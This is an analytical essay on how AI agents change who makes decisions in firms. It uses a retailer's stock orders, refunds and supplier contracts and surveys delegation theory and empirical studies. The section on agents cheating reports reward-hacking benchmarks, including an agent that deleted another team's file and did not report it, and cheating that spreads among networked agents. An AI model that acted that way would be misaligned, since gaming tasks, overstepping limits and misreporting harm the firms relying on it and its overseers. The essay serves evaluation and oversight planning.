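*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of tool in American and European manufacturing firms. In Garicano's model, information tools let workers solve a larger share of problems themselves, and communication tools make it easier to ask someone else for help. Plant managers had more autonomy where they had information tools that combine a firm's data on stock, orders and production, as did production workers with computer-aided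 design and manufacturing. Internal company networks, which are communication tools, were associated with less autonomy for both groups.

Bloom and colleagues came closer to showing causation than most of this research. They used differences in adoption caused by a firm's distance from where the planning software originated, and by telephone regulation that made networks more expensive in some countries. These differences are less likely to reflect how much managers already wanted to delegate, and using them strengthened the results. An AI agent combines the two kinds of tool and can also make the decision itself, which neither kind could do, so we cannot assume the findings apply to it.

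Findings from later studies of data analysis differ on whether it goes with more or less delegation. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares more than 25,000 manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015, a period when the use of predictive analytics grew markedly. Headquarters chose which data to collect, and this was associated with less delegation of decisions to the plants.

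Lehmann (2026) found in *HR analytics* that Swiss organizations that used data analysis to manage staff had more decentralised decision-making, in both operational and strategic matters. Lehmann expected effects in both directions. The analysis can give headquarters knowledge that only local managers used to have, but it can also give local managers new information and make it easier to see how they use their authority, which makes delegation safer.

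Lehmann's statistical method combines a model of which organizations adopt the analysis with a model of how decision rights vary with their characteristics. It can give a correct estimate even if one model is wrong, but it cannot correct for unmeasured differences between organizations, such as having a chief executive who likes both data and delegation. The American and Swiss results also concern different decisions in different kinds of organization, so both could be right. Together they make it unlikely that better analysis always moves decisions towards headquarters.

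*AI-Native Firms*, a newer working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same industry and age. The sample includes startups from the investment programme Y Combinator and others that received their first venture funding between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller, and their hierarchies were flatter by half a level of seniority. Their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each roughly 15% lower, and their share of engineers was 13% higher. Investors valued the two groups about equally.

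This comparison may not show the effect of AI, because founders who choose to build an AI company may prefer small teams anyway. A flat hierarchy also doesn't show who makes the decisions, since a startup with few managers may have given its staff wide authority or may have a founder who approves everything. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows mathematically that AI can reduce the best number of levels in a hierarchy if a firm with extra levels could remove one without raising its costs. That condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and an established retailer would have to check that it holds before copying a startup's structure.

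### Does AI make specific knowledge general?

If AI made local knowledge easy to transfer, the main reason for leaving decisions with local people would disappear. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that sufficiently powerful AI will make much of this knowledge transferable. It can read records that used to sit in filing cabinets, learn skills from examples of experts' work, and find patterns that no person could. It also lets headquarters process far more information at once.

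They express the argument in a model of a headquarters and *N* local managers. Headquarters can process information about only *K* of the local businesses. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of local effort by *λ*, and a manager working alone could realise a share *α* of that effort's uncoordinated value. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

*λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))*.

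With 200 shops and an *α* of 0.2, if headquarters can process only 50 shops, centralising is better in the model when coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 4.8. If AI lets headquarters process all 200, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. Centralising may also be better at lower values. The model is about who owns the shops, whereas the retailer already owns them all and is only deciding who orders the stock. The model therefore supports the general conclusion, that being able to process more shops strengthens the case for centralising, better than it supports any particular threshold.

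Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much hard-to-transfer knowledge is at headquarters. In a franchise chain, much of the local work already follows a written manual, while headquarters has the skill in marketing and supply chains. AI could give a single restaurant owner the forecasting and stock planning that once required a large company. The AI adviser that brought the shop manager's costs down to $270 illustrates the same possibility. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also move outward, but expect centralization where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

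Both sides assume that the knowledge will be transferred. That depends on how much of it the firm can record, how much its staff are willing to share, and how much nobody can put into words.

#### What the firm can record

AI removes one of the obstacles that Jensen and Meckling describe. The manager used to guess in advance which facts would matter, because nobody at head office could read everything. An AI agent can read every note from every shop before each order, so the manager no longer has to make that guess.

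Much of what stores knew was already moving to headquarters before that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 had a system that generated replenishment orders for each store. Central managers decided what each store would stock. The case shows that a large retailer can run this way, but not how well its stores would have done with local ordering.

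Records have gaps that are easy to overlook. If a shop sells out of milk at four in the afternoon, the till records the 40 crates sold but not the 55 that customers wanted. An AI that learns only from the sales figures may keep ordering 40. The retailer can partly fix this by recording when each shelf becomes empty, which is an inexpensive way to turn specific knowledge into general knowledge.

To find such gaps, the retailer could take 50 orders that went badly wrong and ask what fact would have prevented each mistake and who had it at the time. Suppose 30 of the facts were already in a database, 12 were known only to someone in the shop, and nobody knew the other 8. Connecting the AI to existing data would address the first 30. For the next 12, the retailer could either let the manager decide or find a way to collect what managers know. Changing who decides would not have prevented the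 last 8 mistakes.

#### What staff have reason to withhold

If a shop manager tells the AI everything they know, its orders improve, but the manager's own judgement becomes less necessary. A manager who expects to lose authority or the job as a result may sensibly keep some of that knowledge private. The manager may also report selectively. For example, a manager who wants full shelves has more reason to mention a street festival that will bring in customers than roadworks that will keep them away.

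Managers may also learn less about local tastes once an AI places the orders. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers who do not control the local business have less reason to learn these tastes, because they gain less from using what they learn. Data from when managers placed the orders may therefore make the AI look better than it will be after a few years of placing them. The retailer should base its weekly figure of $200 for the AI's poor information partly on a trial in which managers know that the AI will decide.

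Automatic records help because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. A till records sales whatever the manager thinks of the AI. Unwillingness to report is a greater problem for supplier contracts, where the most useful knowledge may be a buyer's private opinion about which dairy will keep its promises.

#### What stays tacit

Knowledge is tacit when the person who has it cannot fully explain it. Older software needed explicit rules, so tacit knowledge stayed with people. AI can learn from examples, so if the retailer has five years of a good manager's orders, an AI may learn to order like that manager without anyone writing down the rules.

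Ide and Talamàs describe such knowledge as "codifiable to machines but not humans". The firm has moved the knowledge to the AI but not to anyone at head office, so a planner who has to ratify the AI's orders may be no better informed than before.

Some knowledge never enters the examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention skills that depend on being physically present, such as reading a customer's face, and rare situations for which little data exists. They expect both limits to shrink as AI improves. Rare situations may be less of a problem for the retailer than they seem, because a capable AI may well be able to work out what a cancelled football match does to beer sales, provided it can learn of the cancellation from its data.

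Tacit knowledge can also disappear from the firm. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how people acquire it through early-career work, and finds that competitive markets automate more of that work than is good for society. If assistant managers never write a stock order, the next generation of shop managers will know less about ordering. The cost of the manager's poor information might then rise from $50 to $150, and handing the decision back would cost more than it does today.

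Who has the knowledge can differ between parts of the same order. Packaged food sells steadily and has good sales records, while sales of fresh food depend more on the weather, the neighbourhood and how the produce looks. The illustrative costs below split the earlier weekly totals between packaged and fresh food, listing the cost of poor information first and the cost of differing aims second.

| Part of the order | Shop manager | AI with the shop's data |
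|---|---|---|
| Packaged food | $5 + $100 = $105 | $30 + $40 = $70 |
| Fresh food | $45 + $150 = $195 | $170 + $40 = $210 |
| Whole order | $300 | $280 |

Having the AI order packaged food and the manager order fresh food costs $265, which is less than having either of them place the whole order. The split saves $15 per shop per week compared with using the AI alone. That saving would disappear if their orders often failed to match, for instance if the AI ordered pasta for a promotion and the manager did not order the fresh sauce to go with it.

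## Judging how far the AI's objectives differ from the firm's

The comparison of weekly stock orders assumed that the AI's differing aims cost $80 per shop. That assumption decided the result, because the AI beat the shop manager by only $20. To estimate this cost, the retailer has to know the objective gap, which is the distance between the choice a delegate prefers and the choice the principal would make with the same information. A manager who wants full shelves has such a gap, and so does an AI agent whose instructions mention empty shelves but not waste, or whose vendor earns a commission on every order.

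Economists have worked out what a principal should do at each size of gap, and one example contains most of the theory.

### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

Suppose the right stock order for a shop on a given day is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, call the right order *x*. The delegate knows *x*, while a planner at head office knows only the range. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The delegate wants to order *x + b*, where the gap *b* is 0.1, or $1,000 too much. These figures are illustrative, but the set-up is standard. Liang, for example, uses it for officials who want a bigger budget than they need to have more subordinates.

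A planner with no information does best by ordering the middle amount, $5,000. The average squared distance from the middle of a range is one-twelfth of the square of its length, so the expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

If the planner hands over the decision, every order is exactly 0.1 too high. The loss is *b*², or 0.010.

Advice is harder to analyze. The planner could ask the delegate for the right figure and then decide. But if the planner believed the answer, the delegate would add $1,000 to it, and if the planner subtracted $1,000, the delegate would add $2,000. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that advice in this position has to be vague to be believable. Instead of an exact figure, the delegate can credibly report that the order should be "low" or "high", provided the boundary between the two is in the right place.

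Call the boundary *m*. After "low" the planner orders the middle of the lower range, *m*/2, and after "high" the middle of the upper range, (1 + *m*)/2. When *x* is exactly at the boundary, the delegate must have no reason to prefer one report to the other, so the order it wants must lie halfway between the planner's two responses:

*m + b = (m/2 + (1 + m)/2) / 2*, which gives *m = 1/2 − 2b*.

With a gap of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3. The planner orders $1,500 after "low" and $6,500 after "high". The two ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, so the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. A third category, such as "medium", would be credible only if the gap were below $833.

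Advice therefore loses three times as much as delegation here, because most of what the delegate knows never reaches the planner. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed that a principal should prefer delegating to taking advice as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. In the stock example, delegation beats an uninformed decision until the gap reaches 0.289, where *b*² equals 1/12. Advice becomes useless at a smaller gap, 0.25, where the boundary falls to zero and the delegate would answer "high" whatever the shop needed. So there is no gap at which this planner should ask for advice and keep the decision.

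Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme, even though ratification looks like the cautious choice. Suppose the shop gets a standing order of $5,000 whenever the planner rejects a proposal. A planner who knows the gap is $1,000 and sees a proposal for $6,500 will infer that the shop needs $5,500, and will reject the proposal because $5,000 is closer to that need. A delegate that expects this has a reason to propose even more, and the planner then learns less from its proposals about what the shop needs. This problem arises when the planner sees only the proposal. A planner who checks the shop's records before deciding can do better, but this takes time.

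Advice can be better than this. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, the informed side honestly reports its conclusions, though not the observations behind them, and the other side accepts them as stated. The outcome is the same as under delegation, so it makes no difference who holds formal authority.

The case against advice is also weaker with an AI because it assumes that the delegate changes its report according to how the planner will use it. A forecasting model that is $1,000 too high every day does not do this, so the planner can subtract $1,000 and get exactly the right order, which is better than delegating. An agent with a target, such as keeping shelves 98% full, may raise its figures once the shops start to receive less than it asked for. The retailer can test for this by applying the correction in 20 shops and checking whether the AI's proposals rise there and not elsewhere.

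### Delegating within limits

A principal can also let the delegate choose from a restricted set of options. Bengt Holmström published an analysis of this problem in 1984. Later research showed that in the example above, the best set is one unbroken range of orders. Since this delegate always wants to order too much, the range needs only a cap.

Let the cap be *k*. The delegate reaches it only when *x* is above *k − b*, and on those days the right order is, on average, midway between *k − b* and 1. The best cap equals that average, so *k = (k − b + 1)/2*. This gives *k = 1 − b*, which is $9,000 for the shop.

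On the 80% of days when the shop needs less than $8,000, the cap has no effect and the loss is 0.01 as before. On the other days the shop gets $9,000, which is at most $1,000 too much or too little, and the average loss is *b*²/3, or 0.0033. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033, or 0.0087. The general formula is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Typical error in an order |
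|---|---|---|
| Planner decides uninformed | 0.083 | $2,890 |
| Planner decides after advice | 0.031 | $1,760 |
| Delegate decides | 0.010 | $1,000 |
| Delegate decides, up to $9,000 | 0.0087 | $930 |

The typical error is the square root of the expected loss, converted to dollars. A cap improves on full delegation by only 13% here, but it helps more when the gap is larger. With a gap of 0.3, delegating without a cap gives an expected loss of 0.090, which is higher than the uninformed planner's. A cap at $7,000 reduces that to 0.054. With the right cap, some delegation remains worthwhile until the gap reaches 0.5, where the cap is $5,000, the same amount the planner would have ordered.

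In practice, the cap is a maximum order in the purchasing system or a limit on a company card. An AI that would otherwise order $9,600 orders $9,000, and nobody reviews the order. Sending larger orders to a planner instead makes no difference if the planner learns only that the AI would have ordered more than $9,000. The planner would infer that the shop needs between $8,000 and $10,000, and would order $9,000. Referring large orders to people is worth their time only if they learn something more about the shop.

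A spending cap does not stop an AI from ordering too little, which could easily happen if its instructions stress avoiding waste. Preventing that requires a spending floor. If the retailer knew the gap was $1,000 but not its direction, a floor of $1,000 and a cap of $9,000 would hold the expected loss to 0.0087 in either direction. A cap also does not help when the gap concerns something other than the amount, since an AI that favours one brand of pasta can do so within any budget.

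In 2008 Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek set out general conditions under which a single range is the best restriction, and showed that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough. One application was the price cap a regulator sets for a monopolist that knows its costs better than the regulator does.

### When the firm does not know the gap

All of this assumes that the planner knows *b*. For a shop manager of ten years' standing that may be nearly true, but a firm that has just bought an AI agent can only attach probabilities. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 90% chance that the gap is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 0.6, or $6,000 too much on every order. With no cap, the expected loss under delegation is

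*0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.038*.

The unlikely case accounts for 94% of the expected loss. The average gap is 0.105, and a firm that planned for a known gap of that size would expect a loss of 0.011, less than a third of the true figure. Its estimate is too low because the expected loss is the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gap, and the firm has left out the variance.

The unlikely case's share of the expected loss depends on the assumption that loss rises with the square of the error. If loss rose in proportion to the error, the share would be 57%. So the retailer should ask what very large errors cost. Surplus tins can wait in the stockroom for a month, but surplus strawberries have to be thrown away and also take space from goods that would have sold.

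Delegation still beats the uninformed planner, with an expected loss of 0.038 against 0.083, and would do so until the chance of the large gap reached 23%. But a cap is now much more valuable. The best cap is 1 minus the square root of the expected squared gap, which is 0.80, or about $8,000, and it halves the expected loss to 0.019. The cap raises the loss from 0.0025 to 0.0046 if the gap turns out to be small, because busy shops sometimes get less than they need, but lowers it from 0.36 to 0.15 if the gap is large.

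The 10% could mean that one order in ten is badly wrong, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that every order is badly wrong. The expected loss is the same, but in the second case 200 shops using copies of the same AI could together over-order by $1.2 million a day. The firm would at least notice such a large and regular error within days, and it can plan to learn from experience before giving the AI more authority.

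### Weighing the gap against ability

The delegate in these examples always knows the right order. A real firm is unsure about an AI's ability as well as its aims, and a capable AI with somewhat different aims may still do better than the firm's own staff. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study this case in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They describe a delegate by the accuracy of its beliefs, the closeness of its values to the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the options and situations it can get to but the principal cannot.

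Their main theorem concerns a principal who is willing to delegate every decision in a varied set. If this principal learned exactly what the delegate believes and wants, and then preferred one action to another, the delegate would have to prefer it too. This much agreement is necessary because, if the two ranked even one pair of actions differently, there would be a possible decision between just those two actions that the principal would regret having delegated.

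Hardly any delegate will meet this condition, which is close to perfect alignment, but firms seldom need to delegate everything. For a limited set of decisions, Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected results with and without delegation, counting the money gained from right decisions and lost from wrong ones. An AI that always favours one pasta brand does not meet the condition for purchasing as a whole, but this bias does no harm if the AI orders only milk.

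One of their examples shows the trade-off between knowledge and aims. Alice can open a box that brings a loss of 5, a gain of 3 or a gain of 8, all equally likely. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. Bob is better informed because he learns one amount that is not in the box, but he values each amount either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, with equal chance. If Bob decides, Alice's average gain is 1.92. If he shared her values, it would be 2.33. His information would add 0.33 to her average gain, but his different values reduce it by 0.42, so she does slightly better by keeping the decision.

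The delegate's fee also matters. In a riskier example, Alice on her own would leave the box closed and gain nothing. Bob is more cautious than she is, but his information would earn her about $23 on average before his fee. The paper sets the fee at $50 and concludes that she should delegate. But in its list of outcomes, she pays only when Bob opens the box and still loses about $2 on average, so she should refuse. If she owed the fee either way, she would lose about $27 on average.

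The range of actions open to an agent, or its reach, can matter more than its knowledge or values. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and goals as Alice but can open two good boxes that she can't, which raises the average gain from 0.67 to 1.9. For the retailer, an AI that can negotiate with 40 dairies may get a better milk contract than a buyer with time for six, even if its judgement of each dairy is slightly off. Greater reach can also increase the damage from bad decisions, because an AI could sign 40 bad contracts in a day, compared with perhaps one for a buyer.

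The framework assumes that both sides hold consistent beliefs and preferences, though Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often don't. The firm must also supply the probabilities, and the answer depends on how accurate they are.

### How models handle conflicting objectives

A laboratory test gives some idea of how much the gap varies between AI models. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, a paper about taxing people whose working hours an AI helps to choose, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) ran five models a total of 4,500 times. In each run the model picked a person's weekly hours from 27 options between 5 and 70. They gave it each option's after-tax income, fatigue, unmet need and overall score. Wages and tax rates varied, but one option always had the highest score.

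In 900 runs, the models were told only to choose the option with the highest score, and they did so 899 times. In the other 3,600 runs, the prompt added a conflicting objective by describing a platform that favoured completed work, with task suggestions, urgency cues and rewards for activity. The table shows what each model did in its 720 runs with the conflicting objective.

| Model | Too many hours | Too few hours | Average loss of score |
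|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 1.66 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 16.02 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 16.16 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 15.43 |

GPT-mini's departures from the best option were mostly upward, as one would expect given that the platform wanted more work, but GLM's were mostly downward. GLM departed less than half as often as GPT-mini but lost almost as much on average, because some of its errors were very large. Its worst single choice lost 1,024 points, compared with 295 for GPT-mini. How often an AI departs from the firm's preferred choice can therefore be quite a misleading guide to the size of the loss.

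A small average error can also hide frequent mistakes. Qwen missed the best option in 31% of runs, but its hours were only 0.15 too high on average because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The departures also varied with wages. GPT-mini and Qwen added hours mainly for people on the lowest wages, while 55 of GLM's 65 downward choices were for people on the highest wages. A single number *b* would describe none of these three models well, and a cap suited to one would do little to limit another's departures.

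The most useful result for a firm may be about how to state the objective. In a separate test, the models had to rank options by the same kind of score. When the prompt displayed the scores, they put the right option first in all 89 valid answers. When it gave only the formula, they did so in 26 of 90, although Claude got the whole ranking right every time. With neither scores nor formula, they did so in 3 of 89, which is not surprising because they could not know how the researchers weighed income against fatigue. So the retailer should probably not rely on a prompt that explains how to balance waste against lost sales. Ordinary software can instead calculate the expected cost of each possible order and show it to the AI.

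The experiment measured recommendations about working hours under instructions that the researchers designed to conflict, so the retailer can't use the results to estimate how large the gap would be on a milk order. The results are still a reason to check the retailer's own instructions for conflicts, such as "never run out" and "cut waste by a fifth", because different models may resolve them in opposite ways.

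### How often agents cheat

An AI can also depart from the firm's aims by finding a shortcut that satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

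*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

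Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A stock-ordering agent could do something similar by marking goods as discontinued so that they no longer count as out of stock.

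Small differences between models mean little because there are few scenarios. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats one time in five in a single scenario and never in the others. A firm whose work resembled that scenario would face a cheating rate of 20%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

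Other tests give different rates for different work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The institute counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. Any such count also depends on what the testers detect. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its own cheating figures show what its review tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

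The rate can also change with an agent's surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, including kinds of agents that rarely cheated alone. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the retailer ran one ordering agent per shop and let all 200 read a common log, a rate measured on agents working alone could be far too low.

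Gray Swan's rates are still useful for choosing between models, and a firm would need a good reason to pick a model that cheats in half its runs. But they measure only how often an agent cheats, and the expected loss also depends on how much harm each cheat does. If every cheat on a stock order amounted to a gap of 0.6, a rate of 8.0% would add 0.029 to the expected loss. With a gap of 0.1, it would add less than 0.001. Neither the tracker nor the laboratory test used the retailer's instructions, data or suppliers, so the retailer has to make its own measurement of the gap.

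### Testing the AI on the firm's own decisions

The retailer can use the definition of the objective gap to estimate it from a sample of past orders. It gives the AI and a panel of experienced staff the same information about each order. Panel members should have no stake in full shelves and should write down their orders before seeing the AI's. The difference between their order and the AI's is an estimate of the gap for that case.

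Suppose, for illustration, that the AI orders $500 more than the panel in 190 of 200 cases and $4,000 more in the other 10. The average gap is $675, which understates the cost of the large differences. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average squared gap is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.4², or 0.010, and the 10 large differences make up 77% of it. The AI is about as costly as one that orders $1,000 more than the panel every time. The retailer should therefore record the squared differences as well as the average, and read the worst cases one by one.

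Some differences will come from the AI's ability rather than its aims. If the AI misread a delivery record, better data or a better model may fix this. The retailer can point out the missed fact and run the case again to tell the two apart. If the order is still $4,000 too high after the correction, that suggests a difference in aims. The retailer can then change the instructions one line at a time to find the cause. Rewriting instructions matters more with an AI than with a manager, because a firm cannot use pay or the threat of dismissal to align the AI's aims with its own.

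The test should use the agent with the same instructions, tools and shared records it has in the shops, and include situations in which a shortcut would improve its measured results. For instance, the retailer could set a waste target that the agent can meet only by failing to record spoiled food. If the vendor earns money from larger orders, the retailer should also compare the agent with one whose maker has no stake in order size.

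If *n* independent test cases show no large gap, the true rate of large gaps could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 stock orders with no large gap, the rate could be as high as 1%, or two orders a day across the chain. Judging those 300 orders at ten minutes each would take one member of the panel 50 hours, which is little time for a decision that the firm makes 73,000 times a year.

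Supplier contracts are harder to test. The retailer signs only 120 a year, so even if a test on a full year's contracts found no bad choices, the true rate could still be 2.5%, or three badly chosen contracts a year at $3 million each. The buyers on the panel will also disagree. If two good buyers given the same offers choose different dairies in a third of cases, and the AI differs from each of them just as often, the retailer cannot tell whether the AI has different aims or only a different opinion.

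## Weighing the cost of delegating against the cost of checking

Testing the AI on past cases gives the retailer a rough idea of how often it makes bad decisions and how much they cost. The retailer can prevent some of these losses by paying people to check the AI's work, but some checks cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

### What delegation costs consist of

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides the cost of delegating, or "agency costs", into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the delegate's decisions in line. They include budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as measuring results, so monitoring is broader here than in Fama and Jensen's four stages. Bonding costs are what the delegate spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. The residual loss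 is the money the principal still loses because the delegate's decisions differ from the best ones.

The firm should minimise the total. Driving the residual loss to zero would usually cost more in monitoring than it saved.

An AI agent makes it worth listing a fourth cost separately, that of specifying the task. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, estimates the time saved by giving an AI a task that takes a person seven hours. The person writes the instructions, spends an hour evaluating the answer, and does the task personally if the answer is bad. With a 72% chance of a good answer, the average saving is three hours, which implies about an hour of writing instructions:

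*0.72 × 7 − 1 − 1 = 3 hours*.

With these two hours of overhead, delegating saves time if the AI succeeds more than 29% of the time. For a task that takes a person two and a half hours, the AI would have to succeed 80% of the time. The estimate assumes that an hour is enough to recognise every bad answer.

A firm that delegates many similar decisions can spread the cost of specifying how to make them. If the retailer spends $20,000 a year writing and testing instructions for refunds, that is 1.4 cents per refund. The same amount spent on instructions for supplier contracts would be $167 per contract.

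Setting a broad goal takes less work than writing detailed rules, but it can make people more willing to ask for dishonest behaviour. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machine agents to do tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they could set a high-level goal or train the machine on examples, instead of telling it precisely what to do. For example, a regional manager who would never write "refuse valid refunds" might be willing to write "cut refund costs by 20%".

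Some kinds of monitoring are much easier with an AI. Software can block every order above a limit and record every action, whereas a shop manager might ignore the limit or forget to write something down. But pay schemes don't work on an AI, and someone still has to judge whether a decision within the limits was a good one.

Bonding changes even more, because a shop manager has a job and a reputation to lose and an AI has neither. Any guarantee has to come from the AI's vendor, which could, for example, agree to pay for every wrong refund. With 4,000 refunds a day, an error rate of 2% and a loss of $30 per error, this would cost the vendor $2,400 a day, which it would presumably charge to the retailer. The guarantee would still be useful because it would give the vendor a reason to reduce errors.

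The vendor can also cause residual loss. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an AI agent may serve alongside those of its user. A retailer that checks only for mistakes could overlook that its agent consistently favors an advertiser's products.

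### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the AI makes an error in a share *e* of its decisions, each error costs *L*, and a reviewer catches a share *q* of the errors at a cost of *c* per decision reviewed. Reviewing a decision saves *e × q × L* on average, so it is worthwhile when

*L > c / (e × q)*.

The figures in this and later calculations are illustrative. The AI errs on 2% of refunds, and a review takes three minutes, costs $1.50 and catches 70% of errors. Review is worth its cost only if an error would cost more than $1.50 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $107. If an error on a typical $30 refund loses the full amount, a $1.50 review saves an average of 42 cents.

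Suppose the AI makes errors in 5% of supplier contracts, each error costs $20,000, and a review costs $120. If the reviewer again catches 70% of errors, each review prevents $700 in losses on average, for a net saving of $580. The retailer should therefore have someone review every contract, even though it should let most refunds go through unreviewed.

The error rate can vary between refunds. Suppose ordinary software can flag a tenth of the refunds, such as those without a receipt, and that these contain 60% of the errors. The error rate among flagged refunds is then 12%, and the threshold falls from $107 to about $18. Reviewing a flagged $30 refund saves an average of $2.52, which is more than the $1.50 it costs.

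| Who decides on a refund | Deciding | Checking | Remaining errors | Total per refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop staff | $1.50 | $0 | $0.90 | $2.40 |
| AI, no review | $0.05 | $0 | $0.60 | $0.65 |
| AI, every refund reviewed | $0.05 | $1.50 | $0.18 | $1.73 |
| AI, flagged tenth reviewed | $0.05 | $0.15 | $0.35 | $0.55 |

The table assumes that shop staff err on 3% of refunds and that running and instructing the AI costs five cents in total. Reviewing every refund leaves the fewest errors but costs three times as much as reviewing only the flagged tenth. Even so, reviewing the 400 refunds flagged each day takes 20 hours at three minutes each, which is a full day's work for two and a half people. If the retailer assigns only one person, that person will have to skip most of the refunds or approve them without reading them properly.

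Reviewers can also do harm by changing correct decisions. If a reviewer reversed 1% of the AI's correct refund decisions, and each reversal cost $30, the average loss would be 29 cents per review, canceling most of the 42 cents that reviewing an average refund saves. The more accurate the AI is, the larger the share of the reviewer's changes that will be mistakes of this kind.

Greater accuracy also raises the threshold. If the AI's error rate on refunds fell from 2% to 0.5%, an error would have to cost $429 to justify a review. For supplier contracts, review is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.86%. But to be reasonably sure of a rate that low, the retailer would need about 350 contracts in a row without an error, which would take almost three years at 120 contracts a year. It should keep reviewing contracts in the meantime, because an unnecessary review costs only $120.

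The formula counts only the value of the errors that reviews correct, but reviews also show whether the error rate has changed. Suppose the retailer reviews 100 randomly chosen refunds a day, at a cost of $150. The reviewers would find about 10 errors a week at an error rate of 2%, and about 34 if the rate jumped to 7%. The extra errors would cost $6,000 a day, so the sample is cheap even though very few of its reviews pay for themselves.

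### When employees decide whether to check

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm decides what people check. In many jobs, though, employees decide for themselves whether to use an AI and how carefully to read its output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice for a fully rational employee, so any neglect of checking in the model is deliberate.

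The employee can do a task personally or delegate it to the AI, and after delegating can put any amount of effort into checking. An employee who finds an error does the task again from scratch. If the employee alone succeeds with probability *w*, the AI succeeds with probability *a*, and the employee's checking catches a share *q* of the AI's errors, delegating succeeds with probability

*a + (1 − a) × q × w*.

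Employees catch more errors when they put more effort into checking, but with diminishing returns. Those who are better at checking catch more errors with the same effort.

The employee and the firm both weigh the chance of success against the effort, but they weigh them differently because the firm usually loses more from a failure and bears only part of the effort cost. In the paper's main numerical example, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the employee and 26 units more to the firm, and the firm bears 30% of the effort cost.

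Suppose the employee is a buyer comparing suppliers' offers, and doing so personally takes effort worth 2 units. Delegating without checking saves that effort but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4 units for the buyer. The buyer therefore gains 0.6 units overall. The firm loses 2.6 units from the lower chance of success and saves only 0.6 in effort costs, so it is 2 units worse off.

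The table applies the paper's formulas to four buyers. Changes are relative to a firm without AI. The ability scores have no natural unit and are useful only for comparing buyers.

| Effort of doing the task | Checking ability | Buyer's best choice | Chance of success | Change for buyer | Change for firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | Delegate, no checking | 65% | +0.60 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | Delegate and check | 80% | +1.64 | +1.69 |
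| 1 | 0.35 | Do the task | 75% | 0 | 0 |
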